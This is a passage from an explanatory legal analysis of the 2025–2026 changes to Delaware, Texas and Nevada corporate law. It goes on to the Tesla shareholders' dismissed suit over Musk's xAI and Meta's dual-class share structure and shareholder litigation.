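The ruling on remedies is binding, and it favours founders whose pay depends on performance. Lawsuits are slow enough that a founder may finish the work before a court rules, as Musk did when he earned every option a year before McCormick's decision. Such a founder can now argue that no court can unwind the bargain. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by asking for money as well as rescission. The Delaware Supreme Court noted that damages can approximate rescission when unwinding a deal is impractical, and that a court can make a disloyal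 fiduciary hand over his profits without restoring everyone to their earlier positions. It also confirmed that judges may cancel only part of a grant. Each of these remedies would have required Tornetta to present evidence of what Musk's work was worth, but he had relied entirely on the argument that Musk's existing shares were enough.

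## New limits on shareholder suits in Delaware, Texas and Nevada, 2025 to 2026

Delaware, Texas and Nevada have made it harder for shareholders to challenge a founder who does business with his own company. Delaware's legislators had already rewritten the law under which Musk lost at trial, and Tesla had left the state, when the Delaware Supreme Court restored his options in December 2025. Legislators in Texas and Nevada passed their own changes within about two months of Delaware's.

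### Why companies left Delaware

After McCormick's 2024 ruling that Musk controlled Tesla, a founder with a large minority stake could not tell in advance whether he counted as a controller. If he did, he needed approval from both an independent committee and the minority shareholders to avoid entire fairness review, as *Match* confirmed the same year.

Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) reports that Lawrence Hamermesh, a law professor at Widener University, attributes the move to Musk's anger at McCormick. Tripadvisor and Dropbox also left Delaware, according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. Delaware's Supreme Court made leaving easier in *Maffei v. Palkon* (February 2025). It applied the business judgment rule to a board's decision to move to Nevada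 because neither the directors nor the controller gained a material benefit that other shareholders did not share.

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 wanted to protect the revenue Delaware gets from companies that pay to incorporate there, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that later defended the law for the state. The governor signed the bill on March 25, 2025, about five weeks after it was announced. Opponents disliked the speed and the drafting. *DE Law Making It Harder to Challenge Certain Corporate Deals*, a critique by Cohen Milstein, a firm that represents shareholders, points out that the law firm that had defended Musk in McCormick's court wrote part of the bill.

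Suppose a founder runs a listed company worth $100 billion and holds 30% of its shares and votes. He also owns an AI start-up worth $4 billion. The company pays him $10 billion in cash for it and so loses $6 billion. He bears $1.8 billion of that loss through his shares, which leaves him with a net gain of $4.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Under Delaware's old law, he might have had to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

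### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

The founder in the example is no longer a controlling shareholder, because he has less than a third of the votes and no right to choose most of the board. Bishop, Grace and Nili (2026), in *Influence Without Control*, count this new boundary between influence and control among the law's most consequential changes. The act, Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), could still make him a controller in two ways. It counts his votes together with those of his affiliates and associates, and people who agree to act together can form a "control group". If he had such an agreement with an investor holding 4%, they would together hold 34% and could count as controllers.

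Even if he doesn't control the company, he has a conflict of interest as a director and officer. The act protects his deal from damages and court orders if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approve it knowing the material facts. The directors must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If neither group gives valid approval, he can still defend the deal as fair.

| The founder's position | Approval he needed before the act to get the business judgment rule | Approval that protects the deal now |
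|---|---|---|
| 30% of the votes, and runs the company | A committee and a minority vote, if a judge found that he had control | The disinterested directors, or a vote of disinterested shareholders |
| 34%, with enough power to count as a controller | A committee and a minority vote | A committee able to negotiate and reject the deal, or a vote of disinterested shareholders |
| A controller who takes the company private | A committee and a minority vote | A committee and a minority vote |

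A committee needs at least two members if the founder is a controller or if most of the board has a conflict. Tesla's one-member committee in 2024 would not have qualified in those circumstances. But the act relaxes the rules on members' independence. Under *Match*, one member with close ties to the controller disqualified the whole committee. Now the approval stands if a majority of the members who are in fact disinterested supported it.

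Directors of listed companies are also presumed disinterested if the board finds that they meet the stock exchange's independence rules. When the deal involves a controller, they must be independent of the controller as well as the company. The founder with 30% is not a controller, so his old friends and business partners can qualify if they have no disqualifying ties to the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a director's interest or relationships.

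The act did not apply to the case over Musk's 2018 pay, because it exempts lawsuits pending on or before February 17, 2025. If it had applied, Musk would not have been a controller, but the defendants would still have needed approval from disinterested directors or properly informed shareholders, or proof that the grant was fair. Tornetta might still have won, given McCormick's findings on Tesla's statements to shareholders and the directors' ties to Musk.

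Lawyers disagree about whether a shareholder with less than a third of the votes can still be a controller. Some law professors argue that the new definition only determines who may use the safe harbours for controllers, and that the older case law still covers everyone else. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls their claim "jaw-dropping". The text gives the professors some support, because its definitions apply "for purposes of this section". But the same section provides that nobody else "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder", which is hard to reconcile with there being controllers outside the definition.

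The act also limits which company records shareholders can inspect before they sue. A shareholder must now describe his purpose and the records he wants with reasonable precision, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. He can normally get only formal documents:

- the charter, the bylaws and certain agreements with shareholders;
- board and committee minutes, and the materials that directors received;
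- three years of shareholder minutes, communications to shareholders and annual accounts;
- the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence.

If the founder texted a director that the price must be $10 billion, the shareholder would probably not see the message. A court can order a company to produce other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need by clear and convincing evidence, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Summary of Recent Changes to Delaware, Nevada, and Texas Corporate Law* (2025) explains. A company that kept no minutes may have to produce an equivalent, which could include messages. Shareholders still have the usual right to demand evidence during a lawsuit, but they may need that evidence earlier to keep the suit from being dismissed.

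### Rutledge v. Clearway

Six weeks after the governor signed the act, Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, asked the courts to strike down part of it. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho. The price was $107 million when the parties agreed to the deal and $117 million when it closed. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. Without that vote, the defendants would have faced entire fairness review under *Match*, but under the new act approval by a properly run committee could end the case.

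The Court of Chancery sent two constitutional questions to the Delaware Supreme Court, which unanimously upheld the act on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*.

Rutledge first argued that the legislature had taken away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery. He relied on *DuPont v. DuPont* (1951), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the legislature move a wife's claim for financial support to a family court that offered her a worse remedy. The justices replied that under the new act Chancery would still hear claims of disloyalty and decide whether a deal qualified for protection, but would apply different rules. They added that his argument would endanger many older statutes, including the one that lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness and the one that sets a minimum shareholding for suits over a public benefit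 corporation's mission.

He also argued that the act destroyed an existing claim, because it covers earlier deals unless someone had sued by February 17, 2025. The justices answered that he could still bring his claim and had no right to expect the law to stay the same. They added that even if he had lost a legal right, the act needed only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

The first answer is persuasive, since legislatures often change the duties that courts enforce. The second is harder on shareholders, because Rutledge kept the right to file his suit but a committee's approval might now defeat it even if he could show the price was unfair. The court presumed that the act was valid. It did not consider whether the act was good policy or decide whether Clearway's committee met the new conditions.

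### Texas's Senate Bill 29

The Texas Legislature went further in May 2025 with *S.B. No. 29* (2025), which writes the business judgment rule into statute for every listed company and for private companies that choose it. A shareholder who sues a director or officer must rebut the presumption that the defendant acted properly and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The complaint must also describe the fraud or misconduct in detail.

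These conditions apply to conflicted deals too, so the founder in the example does not need a committee to avoid liability. If he disclosed his interest and honestly believed his start-up was worth $10 billion, the shareholders would probably have no claim for the $6 billion loss. They would have a much better claim if he had hidden a $4 billion valuation from the board. But the inspection rules exclude emails and texts unless the message itself carried out a company action. A listed company may also refuse to open its records if it reasonably concludes that the request is connected to an expected derivative suit.

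A founder who wants more certainty can have the company ask a court to rule in advance that a committee's members are independent. The company must notify its shareholders, who may take part, and the judge chooses a lawyer to represent them. The finding is decisive unless someone later produces evidence of a conflict that the court did not see. Shareholders get a hearing before the deal, though they may have had little chance to investigate.

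Most shareholders may never get to argue fraud in court, because the act lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a board can add the requirement without a shareholder vote if the company's bylaws allow it. In the example, the plaintiffs would need $3 billion in shares. A pension fund with $500 million invested would lose $30 million through the overpriced deal but could not sue alone.

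Tesla has adopted a 3% ownership threshold for shareholder suits. It has more than 3.3 billion shares, so 3% is about 100 million of them, worth about $40 billion at $400 a share. Bloomberg Government reports that, for Tesla, the rule "means just Musk". Large index-fund managers also hold more than 3% on behalf of their clients, but they very rarely bring such suits. By contrast, a shareholder with $2 million in shares can sue a listed Delaware public benefit corporation over its mission.

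Senate Bill 1057, in force since September 2025, lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals as well. It is open to Texas companies that have their main office in the state or a listing on a Texas exchange. If a company opts in, anyone making a proposal must:

- hold voting shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the total;
- have held them for at least six months before the meeting;
- solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

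A shareholder might propose that the company put all future deals with its founder to a vote of the minority shareholders. Many funds could meet the $1 million requirement, but contacting the holders of two-thirds of the votes could be expensive. The rule does not cover director nominations, so shareholders can still try to replace the board. That does little to help them against a founder who holds most of the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX. SpaceX, another Texas company, also sends shareholders' claims to arbitration.

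### Nevada's protection for controllers

For decades, Nevada has protected directors and officers from most damages claims. Under *NRS 78.138*, they are personally liable only if a shareholder rebuts the presumption that they acted properly and proves a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In May 2025, the state extended similar protection to controlling shareholders through AB 239.

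In Nevada, only a shareholder with the votes to elect most of the directors now counts as a controller, according to Simpson Thacher's *Nevada Adopts Significant Corporate Law Amendments* (2025). A controller's only duty is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer commit a breach of duty for which that person is liable and from which the controller profits. If a committee of disinterested directors approves a deal, the law presumes that the controller did not breach this duty.

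The founder with 30% would normally owe no duty as a shareholder. He would still owe duties as a director and chief executive, but the other shareholders could recover damages only by proving something like fraud. If they learn of the purchase in time, they might do better to ask a court to stop it, because the statute limits damages.

In "In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook," published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, University of Virginia law professor Michal Barzuza argues that Nevada has in practice ended court review of controllers' self-dealing. She describes a case in which a company's two top executives drafted their own pay contracts and approved each other's. The shareholders' suit could not proceed because their complaint lacked enough evidence of wrongful intent, which she says shareholders must find without access to board minutes. Nevada's secretary of state has argued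 that the protection in the state's 1987 law does not cover self-dealing. Barzuza replies that courts have not applied it that way, and that a sponsor of the law openly offered protection from loyalty claims to attract companies.

Texas and Nevada also want to match Delaware's specialist judges:

| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court for company disputes | Court of Chancery | Business Court, open since September 2024 | No separate business court; voters could approve one in 2027 at the earliest |
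| Juries | None | A company can exclude them in its charter or bylaws | A company can exclude them in its charter, with a shareholder vote |

In Texas, an investor who buys shares after a company has ruled out jury trials is treated as having knowingly agreed to give up a jury. The governor appoints the Texas Business Court's judges for two-year terms, while Delaware's Chancery judges serve for twelve years. A Texas judge who rules against a powerful founder may therefore soon need the governor to reappoint them.

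### Fewer suits or weaker checks

Supporters argue that bad lawsuits hurt shareholders as a whole, through legal fees, settlements and lost executive time. The Texas Legislature's analysis of Senate Bill 29 says the bill will shield directors from "frivolous suits". The SolarCity case gives this argument some support, because it took years of litigation to establish that Tesla had paid a fair price. Under Delaware's new act, the shareholder vote for that deal might have ended the case early, provided Tesla had given shareholders the important facts.

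The case over Musk's pay supports opponents of these limits. Shareholders had approved the grant, and only evidence from the suit showed how little the directors had bargained. Ending suits early saves money when the founder has behaved well, but it also keeps evidence of misconduct from coming out. Delaware's act reduces this risk by requiring independent approval or proof of fairness. Texas and Nevada require neither, so their shareholders depend much more on proving deliberate wrongdoing.

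Investors' reaction to Delaware's act offers some evidence about its effect. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. Around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill's announcement, it measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return a statistical model predicts. Delaware companies did 1.4% worse on average, after adjusting for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics. Khoo and Tallarita put the loss at roughly $700 billion in their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

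The losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders or several classes of shares, where weaker rules on conflicts of interest posed the greatest risk to investors. This pattern makes the study more convincing than the average loss alone would. But the bill affected every Delaware company on the same day, so other news that hurt Delaware companies more than the rest could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

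A simpler study of S&P 500 companies did not find clear harm. *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) compared Delaware companies with others, weighting each company equally and not adjusting for differences between them. It suggests that the largest companies may face less risk of misconduct, that investors may have expected the bill, or that the bill's benefits may equal its costs. The two studies can both be right about the companies they cover, but the S&P 500 accounts for most of the value of the American stock market, so the S&P 500 result casts more doubt on the $700 billion total than on the finding about controlled companies.

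Share prices also provide little evidence about the effect of moving to another state. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* found an average abnormal return of −0.22% on the day companies announced a move (47 cases) and +0.16% on the day the outcome became known (31 cases). Neither figure was statistically significant. But with so few companies, the announcement result is consistent with anything from an average loss of about 1% to a gain of about 0.6%, so it does not show that moving is harmless.

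In April 2026, nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 were still chartered in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Government. Supporters of Senate Bill 21 can credit it for this, but the threat of companies leaving may have been exaggerated. About a decade earlier, Delaware banned company rules that made shareholders pay the other side's legal costs, and critics predicted that companies would leave then too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* found that they did not leave in significant numbers.

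Founders may be more willing than ordinary boards to leave Delaware, because they gain most from weaker rules on conflicts of interest and can supply many of the votes needed to move. Many of the recent proposals to leave came from companies with controlling shareholders, according to *Dexit Averted?*, Pomerantz's report on a panel discussion. Even if most Fortune 500 companies stay, the companies that leave may therefore be those where minority shareholders most need protection.

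## Tesla shareholders' suit over xAI, 2024 to 2026

Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas stopped a lawsuit in which shareholders sought to make Musk give Tesla his stake in xAI. They sued on June 13, 2024, hours before a shareholder vote approved the move, and accused Musk of using Tesla's staff, chips and data to build a competitor. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because a new Tesla bylaw required such suits to be filed in Texas. No court has ruled on whether the accusations are true.

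In the SolarCity and pay cases, Tesla had made a deal with Musk or his relatives, so a judge could ask whether the terms were fair. Tesla made no deal when Musk founded xAI, so the plaintiffs needed a rule about businesses that a director starts for himself.

### When a business opportunity belongs to the company

Under the corporate opportunity doctrine, a director or officer may not take for himself a business that in fairness belongs to his company. The leading case concerned Pepsi-Cola and Charles Guth, who in 1931 was president of Loft, a company that made candy and syrups and ran soda fountains. Guth wanted to stop serving Coca-Cola at the fountains because its maker refused Loft a discount. Pepsi's maker had just gone bankrupt, and Guth took for himself the chance to buy Pepsi's formula and trademark cheaply. He built the business with Loft's money, factory and staff, and he and an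 allied company ended up with 91% of Pepsi's shares.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order giving those shares to Loft. In *Guth v. Loft, Inc* (1939), Layton wrote that the company can claim such gains whether or not it suffered a loss, because the aim is to remove the temptation to be disloyal. Later courts have condensed his opinion into four conditions. A director may not take an opportunity if:

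- the company can afford it;
- it falls within the company's line of business;
- the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it;
- taking it would put the director in conflict with his duties to the company.

He may take an opportunity that came to him personally if it is not essential to the company, the company has no interest in it, and he does not misuse the company's resources to pursue it.

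Layton read "line of business" broadly, to cover any activity that a company has the knowledge, experience and ability to pursue and that suits its "reasonable needs and aspirations for expansion". The Pepsi plan qualified because Loft already made syrups and had some wholesale trade, even though Loft was mainly a regional retailer and the plan required wholesale distribution of at least a million gallons of syrup a year.

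A director who takes a business opportunity can be protected if the company was not interested in it. Robert Broz, a director of the mobile-phone company CIS, paid $7.2 million for a licence in northern Michigan for his own phone business. CIS had recently left bankruptcy and was selling licences, and its chief executive had told Broz it did not want this one. However, a company that was about to take over CIS wanted the licence. In *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc.* (1996), Veasey ruled for Broz, holding that he did not have to consider the plans of a company that had not yet bought CIS. Veasey added that no single condition decides a case, and that directors can protect themselves by offering the opportunity to the board first but are not required to.

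Since 2000, Delaware has also let companies waive their interest in business opportunities in advance, through the charter or a board decision. Glassman (2025), in *Delaware Modernizes Corporate Opportunity and Conflict-of-Interest Law*, explains that the waiver can cover whole categories of business and name the people who benefit. Investment firms use these waivers because their partners often sit on the boards of several companies in one industry. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Enforces Agreement To Waive Corporate Opportunity Claims* describes a 2018 case, *Alarm.com v. ABS Capital Partners*, in which a waiver defeated even a claim that an investor had misused trade secrets. If Tesla's board had waived its interest in AI start-ups before Musk founded xAI, the plaintiffs would have had little hope of claiming his shares. Merely tolerating xAI would not have been a waiver, because the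 statute requires a charter provision or an act of the board.

### What the shareholders alleged

The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individuals, Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro, brought a derivative suit against Musk and Tesla's directors, accusing the directors of failing to supervise him. The plaintiffs called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could "start a competing company, and then divert talent and resources" to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). They asked for damages and for Musk to hand over his equity in xAI, according to Ars Technica's *Tesla investors sue Elon Musk for diverting carmaker's resources to xAI* (2024).

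Rhode Island's public employees' pension fund had sued three days earlier over xAI, Musk's purchase of Twitter and his sales of Tesla shares. The fund expressly accused him of usurping a corporate opportunity. The Cleveland fund objected to much the same conduct, but claimed that Musk had breached his duty of loyalty by founding and running xAI. The Court of Chancery combined the two cases in January 2025.

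Some of the facts come from Musk's public statements. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024), a critic of Musk, collected many of them in a letter to Tesla's chair. The figure for departing staff comes from the complaint, as reported in National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*.

| Subject | What Musk or his companies have acknowledged | What the plaintiffs alleged |
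|---|---|---|
| Tesla's business | Musk wrote in January 2024 that Tesla was an "AI/robotics company" that looked to many like a carmaker | Tesla and xAI were "clear competitors" |
| Staff | Musk discussed the move of Ethan Knight, a Tesla machine-learning scientist, to xAI and said Knight had been going to join OpenAI | At least 11 employees left Tesla for xAI, and Musk treated the two companies' engineers as one group |
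| Nvidia chips | Musk wrote that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse | He diverted chips that Tesla needed to X and xAI |
| Data | xAI's launch announcement said it would work with Tesla | xAI had used Tesla's data, or would use it, without paying properly |

The chip allegation has the best outside evidence. In an internal memo from December 2023, Nvidia staff wrote that Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100 processors from Tesla to X. Warren considers his explanation inconsistent with his April 2024 forecast that Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. Both statements could be true, because Tesla could have had no building ready for the chips in January and still needed them by December. But some customers were waiting years for these processors, so Tesla's place in the queue was valuable. A director bargaining only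 for Tesla would have asked X for something in return.

The data allegation is the weakest. The plaintiffs made it "on information and belief", meaning they suspected it but lacked direct knowledge, and they did not say definitively whether xAI had already taken any data.

The departures are harder to judge, since employees are free to change jobs. Musk said in 2023 that some of the best AI engineers would join a start-up but not a large company like Tesla. If so, Tesla might have lost people like Knight anyway. The plaintiffs answered that Musk could have set up xAI as a Tesla subsidiary, which might have attracted the same people while keeping the value for Tesla's shareholders.

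In January 2024, Musk posted a request for about 25% of Tesla's votes, saying that without them he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and would prefer to build products elsewhere. He was free to resign and do so, but he remained Tesla's chief executive, and xAI was already ten months old. The post helps the plaintiffs because it suggests he thought Tesla and another of his companies could each build at least some of the same AI products.

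### Whether Tesla had a claim to xAI

Two of the four conditions favour the plaintiffs. Tesla could probably have afforded an AI start-up, since Musk asked X users in July 2024 whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, and it later invested $2 billion. The conflict is also hard to deny, because Tesla and xAI needed the same scarce engineers and chips. Musk had cited Tesla's competition with OpenAI for staff as a reason for leaving OpenAI's board in 2018.

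The main dispute is over Tesla's line of business and its interest in xAI's work. In April 2025 Musk and the other directors asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had failed to show that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025) reports that they called the remaining claims attacks on "routine business judgments that yielded no unfair profit". They also pointed to Tesla's "astronomical returns" and said the plaintiffs wanted to "nitpick" Musk's behaviour.

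The argument about chatbots is serious because Tesla trained AI to drive cars and control robots, while xAI's main product was a language model. Under *Guth*, directors may also run an independent competing business as long as they breach no duty to the company. If Tesla's board had never planned to build a language model, Musk could compare himself to Broz, whose company did not want the licence he bought.

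Yet self-driving software and a chatbot are at least as closely related as candy shops and a national syrup business were, and Tesla had engineers and computers suited to training large models. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla before he left OpenAI's board, and OpenAI has written that he then planned to build a rival AGI project inside Tesla. OpenAI is his opponent in court, but if its account is accurate, he once saw general AI as a natural expansion for Tesla. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that Tesla still had that interest in 2023.

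Tesla's high returns are a weak defense against the claim for Musk's xAI shares, because *Guth* does not require a loss. They matter more to the claim for damages. At a hearing in October 2025, John Nicolaou, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had lost Musk's time, worth "billions and billions and billions of dollars", to X and xAI. The directors' lawyer, Boris Feldman, warned that letting the claims proceed would make the court "a corporate nanny", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* (2025). His warning has some force regarding Musk's time, because many chief executives have outside interests and Tesla's board had never required him to give the company a fixed amount of time, but less regarding the chips, which Tesla had ordered.

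The amount Tesla could recover depends on whether the plaintiffs could prove that Musk took an opportunity belonging to Tesla or only that he misused its resources. If the 12,000 chips cost $30,000 each, or $360 million in total, and Tesla received replacements six months late, the delay cost it $18 million at 10% a year, plus any losses it could prove from stalled projects. Investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024. If Musk owned half of it and a court found that the opportunity had been Tesla's, he would have had to give Tesla $12 billion worth of xAI shares. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so a court would now have to work out which of his SpaceX shares came from his original xAI stake.

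### The dismissal in April 2026

When the plaintiffs sued, Tesla's bylaws required derivative suits to be filed in Delaware's courts. But Tesla had announced on April 17, 2024 that it would ask shareholders to approve the move to Texas and a bylaw sending such suits to the Texas Business Court. Holders of 63% of its shares approved both on June 13, a few hours after the Cleveland fund sued.

McCormick, who had ruled against Musk over his pay, heard the arguments on the bylaw but never ruled on them. Musk accused her of bias, saying she had endorsed a LinkedIn post that mocked his loss in another case. McCormick said that if she had done so, it was by accident. She stepped aside and drew Scrabble tiles to choose another judge, Bloomberg Government reports. The case went to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, who dismissed it on April 13, 2026.

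Delaware's courts already accepted that a bylaw on where to sue can cover conduct from before its adoption. The plaintiffs argued that it could not also cover a suit that someone had already filed. David's opinion rejects each of their main arguments:

| The plaintiffs' argument | David's answer |
|---|---|
| The right court depends on the facts on the day of filing | That rule comes from a federal statute on transfers between federal courts; some state courts look at the date when the defendant appears |
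| By suing, they had secured their right to a Delaware court | Shareholders accept that bylaws can change, and a defendant can still object to the court after a plaintiff files |
| Delaware's statutes preserve a departing company's obligations and stop bylaws from closing Delaware's courts to these suits | Tesla had no fixed obligation to litigate in Delaware, and it was no longer a Delaware company when it adopted the bylaw |
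| Tesla misled shareholders about the move, and Texas law is worse for them | Nobody said Tesla had misled them about where they would have to sue, and she would not rank the two states' laws |

David also cited two California rulings and one from a federal court in Massachusetts that had enforced bylaws adopted after a derivative suit began. In one of them, *Sanchez v. Robbins* (2024), the board voted to move the company only after a shareholder had sued. Tesla had a stronger case because it had announced its plan before any of these plaintiffs sued, and none of the defendants had yet responded. Benjamin Edwards, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Bloomberg Government that a shareholder vote to leave should not become a signal to file suits that the new state would prohibit.

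Jessica Erickson of the University of Richmond worries that other companies could move before shareholders sue. Shareholders in Delaware usually inspect a company's records first, so a damaging request could alert the company to a possible suit. David's main safeguard is that a judge can refuse to apply a bylaw when the result would be unfair, for example if the parties have already spent months litigating. That protects a plaintiff whose case is well under way, but it may not help one who is still inspecting records.

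Michael Perry, a third plaintiff in the combined proceedings, was suing over Musk's sales of Tesla shares. In 2023, in connection with his request to see Tesla's records, he had signed an agreement to bring any resulting derivative suit only in Delaware. David held that this promise bound Perry but not Tesla, which could give up its right to a Delaware court. Her reading follows the wording of the agreement, but it left Perry with no court he could rely on, because he had promised to sue only in Delaware and Tesla could still have the case dismissed there.

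Ann Lipton, of the University of Colorado, thinks David wanted to take political pressure off the court. She notes that Delaware's judges have rarely given up cases that depend on Delaware law. Tesla conceded that Delaware law governs the merits of claims from before the move, so a Texas judge would have to apply *Guth* and *Broz*.

### The appeal and a possible case in Texas

The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). In early December the appeal appeared to be pending, and it was unclear whether anyone had refiled the claims in Texas. Even if the plaintiffs win, the case will return to the Court of Chancery, which will still have to decide the defendants' other arguments, including that the plaintiffs should first have asked Tesla's board to sue.

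Tesla's 3% ownership threshold might stop the plaintiffs in Texas before a court reached the merits. Lawrence Hamermesh told Bloomberg Government that he would not want to predict whether a Texas judge would apply that rule to claims governed by Delaware law. If the rule counts as procedural, Texas courts would normally apply it. Christine Hurt, of Southern Methodist University, points out that the plaintiffs probably could not have foreseen the rule when they sued. The shareholders who voted for the move to Texas in June 2024 could hardly have foreseen it either, which weakens David's argument that they had chosen where to pursue these claims.

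Musk could argue that a new suit in Texas would be subject to Delaware's 2025 act on conflicts of interest, which exempted suits already pending. The act would help him only if disinterested directors or shareholders had approved his work at xAI. Texas also generally allows four years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty. Musk formed xAI in March 2023, so if plaintiffs wait for the appeal, the deadline to challenge its founding could pass in March 2027.

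## Meta's share classes and the Groq investors' suit, 2016 to 2026

Tesla's shareholders can at least outvote Musk, who holds well under half of the votes. Meta's shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, and in October 2026 his own holding companies approved a new class of stock without a shareholder meeting. Other shareholders sued a week later. The same month, two former engineers of Groq, a start-up that makes AI chips, sued over a deal that gave its technology and much of its staff to the chipmaker Nvidia. They say shareholders should have had a vote. (Groq is unrelated to xAI's chatbot, Grok.)

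### How 13% of the shares gives 61% of the votes

Meta has about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and about 343 million Class B shares with ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Class B. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this gives him 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the company. If a founder owns a fraction *e* of all the shares, and his shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, he has 10*e*/(1 + 9*e*) of the votes. For 13.4% the formula gives 60.7%, close to the reported 60.6%. Such a founder keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one-eleventh of the company (about 9.1%).

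Meta (2026) reported that about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in its annual meeting that May. If all the Class A shares had backed a proposal and all the Class B shares had opposed it, the proposal would have received 34% of the votes. A shareholder proposal that wins a third of the vote at Meta may therefore have the support of almost every ordinary investor.

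Zuckerberg's share of the votes falls when he sells Class B shares, which then convert to Class A, and when Meta issues Class A shares to staff or investors. For years Meta offset the new shares by buying back existing ones, which helped raise his voting share from 53.7% in 2013. But buybacks use cash that Meta now wants for data centres. Gerut notes that Meta had bought back no shares for four quarters and expected to spend $135 billion to $140 billion on capital projects in 2026.

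### The plan that Facebook withdrew in 2017

Zuckerberg had earlier tried to reduce his stake in the company without losing votes. In April 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed giving shareholders two non-voting Class C shares for each share they held. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had recently promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. The new stock would have meant he could have sold or given away two-thirds of his economic stake and kept all his votes.

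Shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that the special committee had obtained almost nothing for them in return. Their best evidence was text messages that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on the committee, had sent Zuckerberg during the negotiations, telling him which of his arguments were working.

Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more. Facebook later paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $67.5 million. The plaintiffs had stopped the plan, but the court never decided whether it was fair, so the case set no precedent for similar plans.

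### Harm to society and to a shareholder's other investments

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, claimed that Meta's directors pursued profit in ways that damaged society and the wider economy, and so reduced the value of its shareholders' other investments. Most investors own shares in many companies, often through index funds, while Zuckerberg's wealth is mostly in Meta.

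Suppose an investor has $20,000 in Meta and $980,000 in other companies. A product raises Meta's value by 5% and lowers the value of the others by 0.2%. The investor gains $1,000 on Meta and loses $1,960 elsewhere, a net loss of $960. Under McRitchie's theory, directors should take that loss into account.

The Court of Chancery rejected the theory in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company and must try to increase its long-term value. He dismissed the case because McRitchie had not alleged that the directors failed to do so.

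The ruling is sensible as company law, because shareholders own different portfolios and a board cannot serve all of them. If Meta's directors had to protect its shareholders' other investments, they might have to compete less aggressively with companies in which those shareholders had invested. But the ruling could matter for AI, because it prevents a pension fund invested across the whole economy from basing a fiduciary claim on its losses from an AI disaster. Those losses would be heavy, however profitable the responsible company had been.

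A shareholder who thinks Meta's AI harms society must instead show that the board wronged Meta itself. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable, or if they consciously ignore signs that it is breaking the law. Meta shareholders sued on this basis after the company agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion federal penalty over users' privacy. The case reached trial in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day. Such a claim is very hard to bring without alleging a breach of the law. For example, a shareholder could not win by showing that a lawful chatbot made teenagers lonelier, unless the board had also wronged Meta.

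Under *McRitchie*, an ordinary board can still delay a model if it reasonably thinks a scandal would later cost the company more than the delay, but only a public benefit corporation's directors may consider harm that never affects the share price.

### The Class C plan of October 2026

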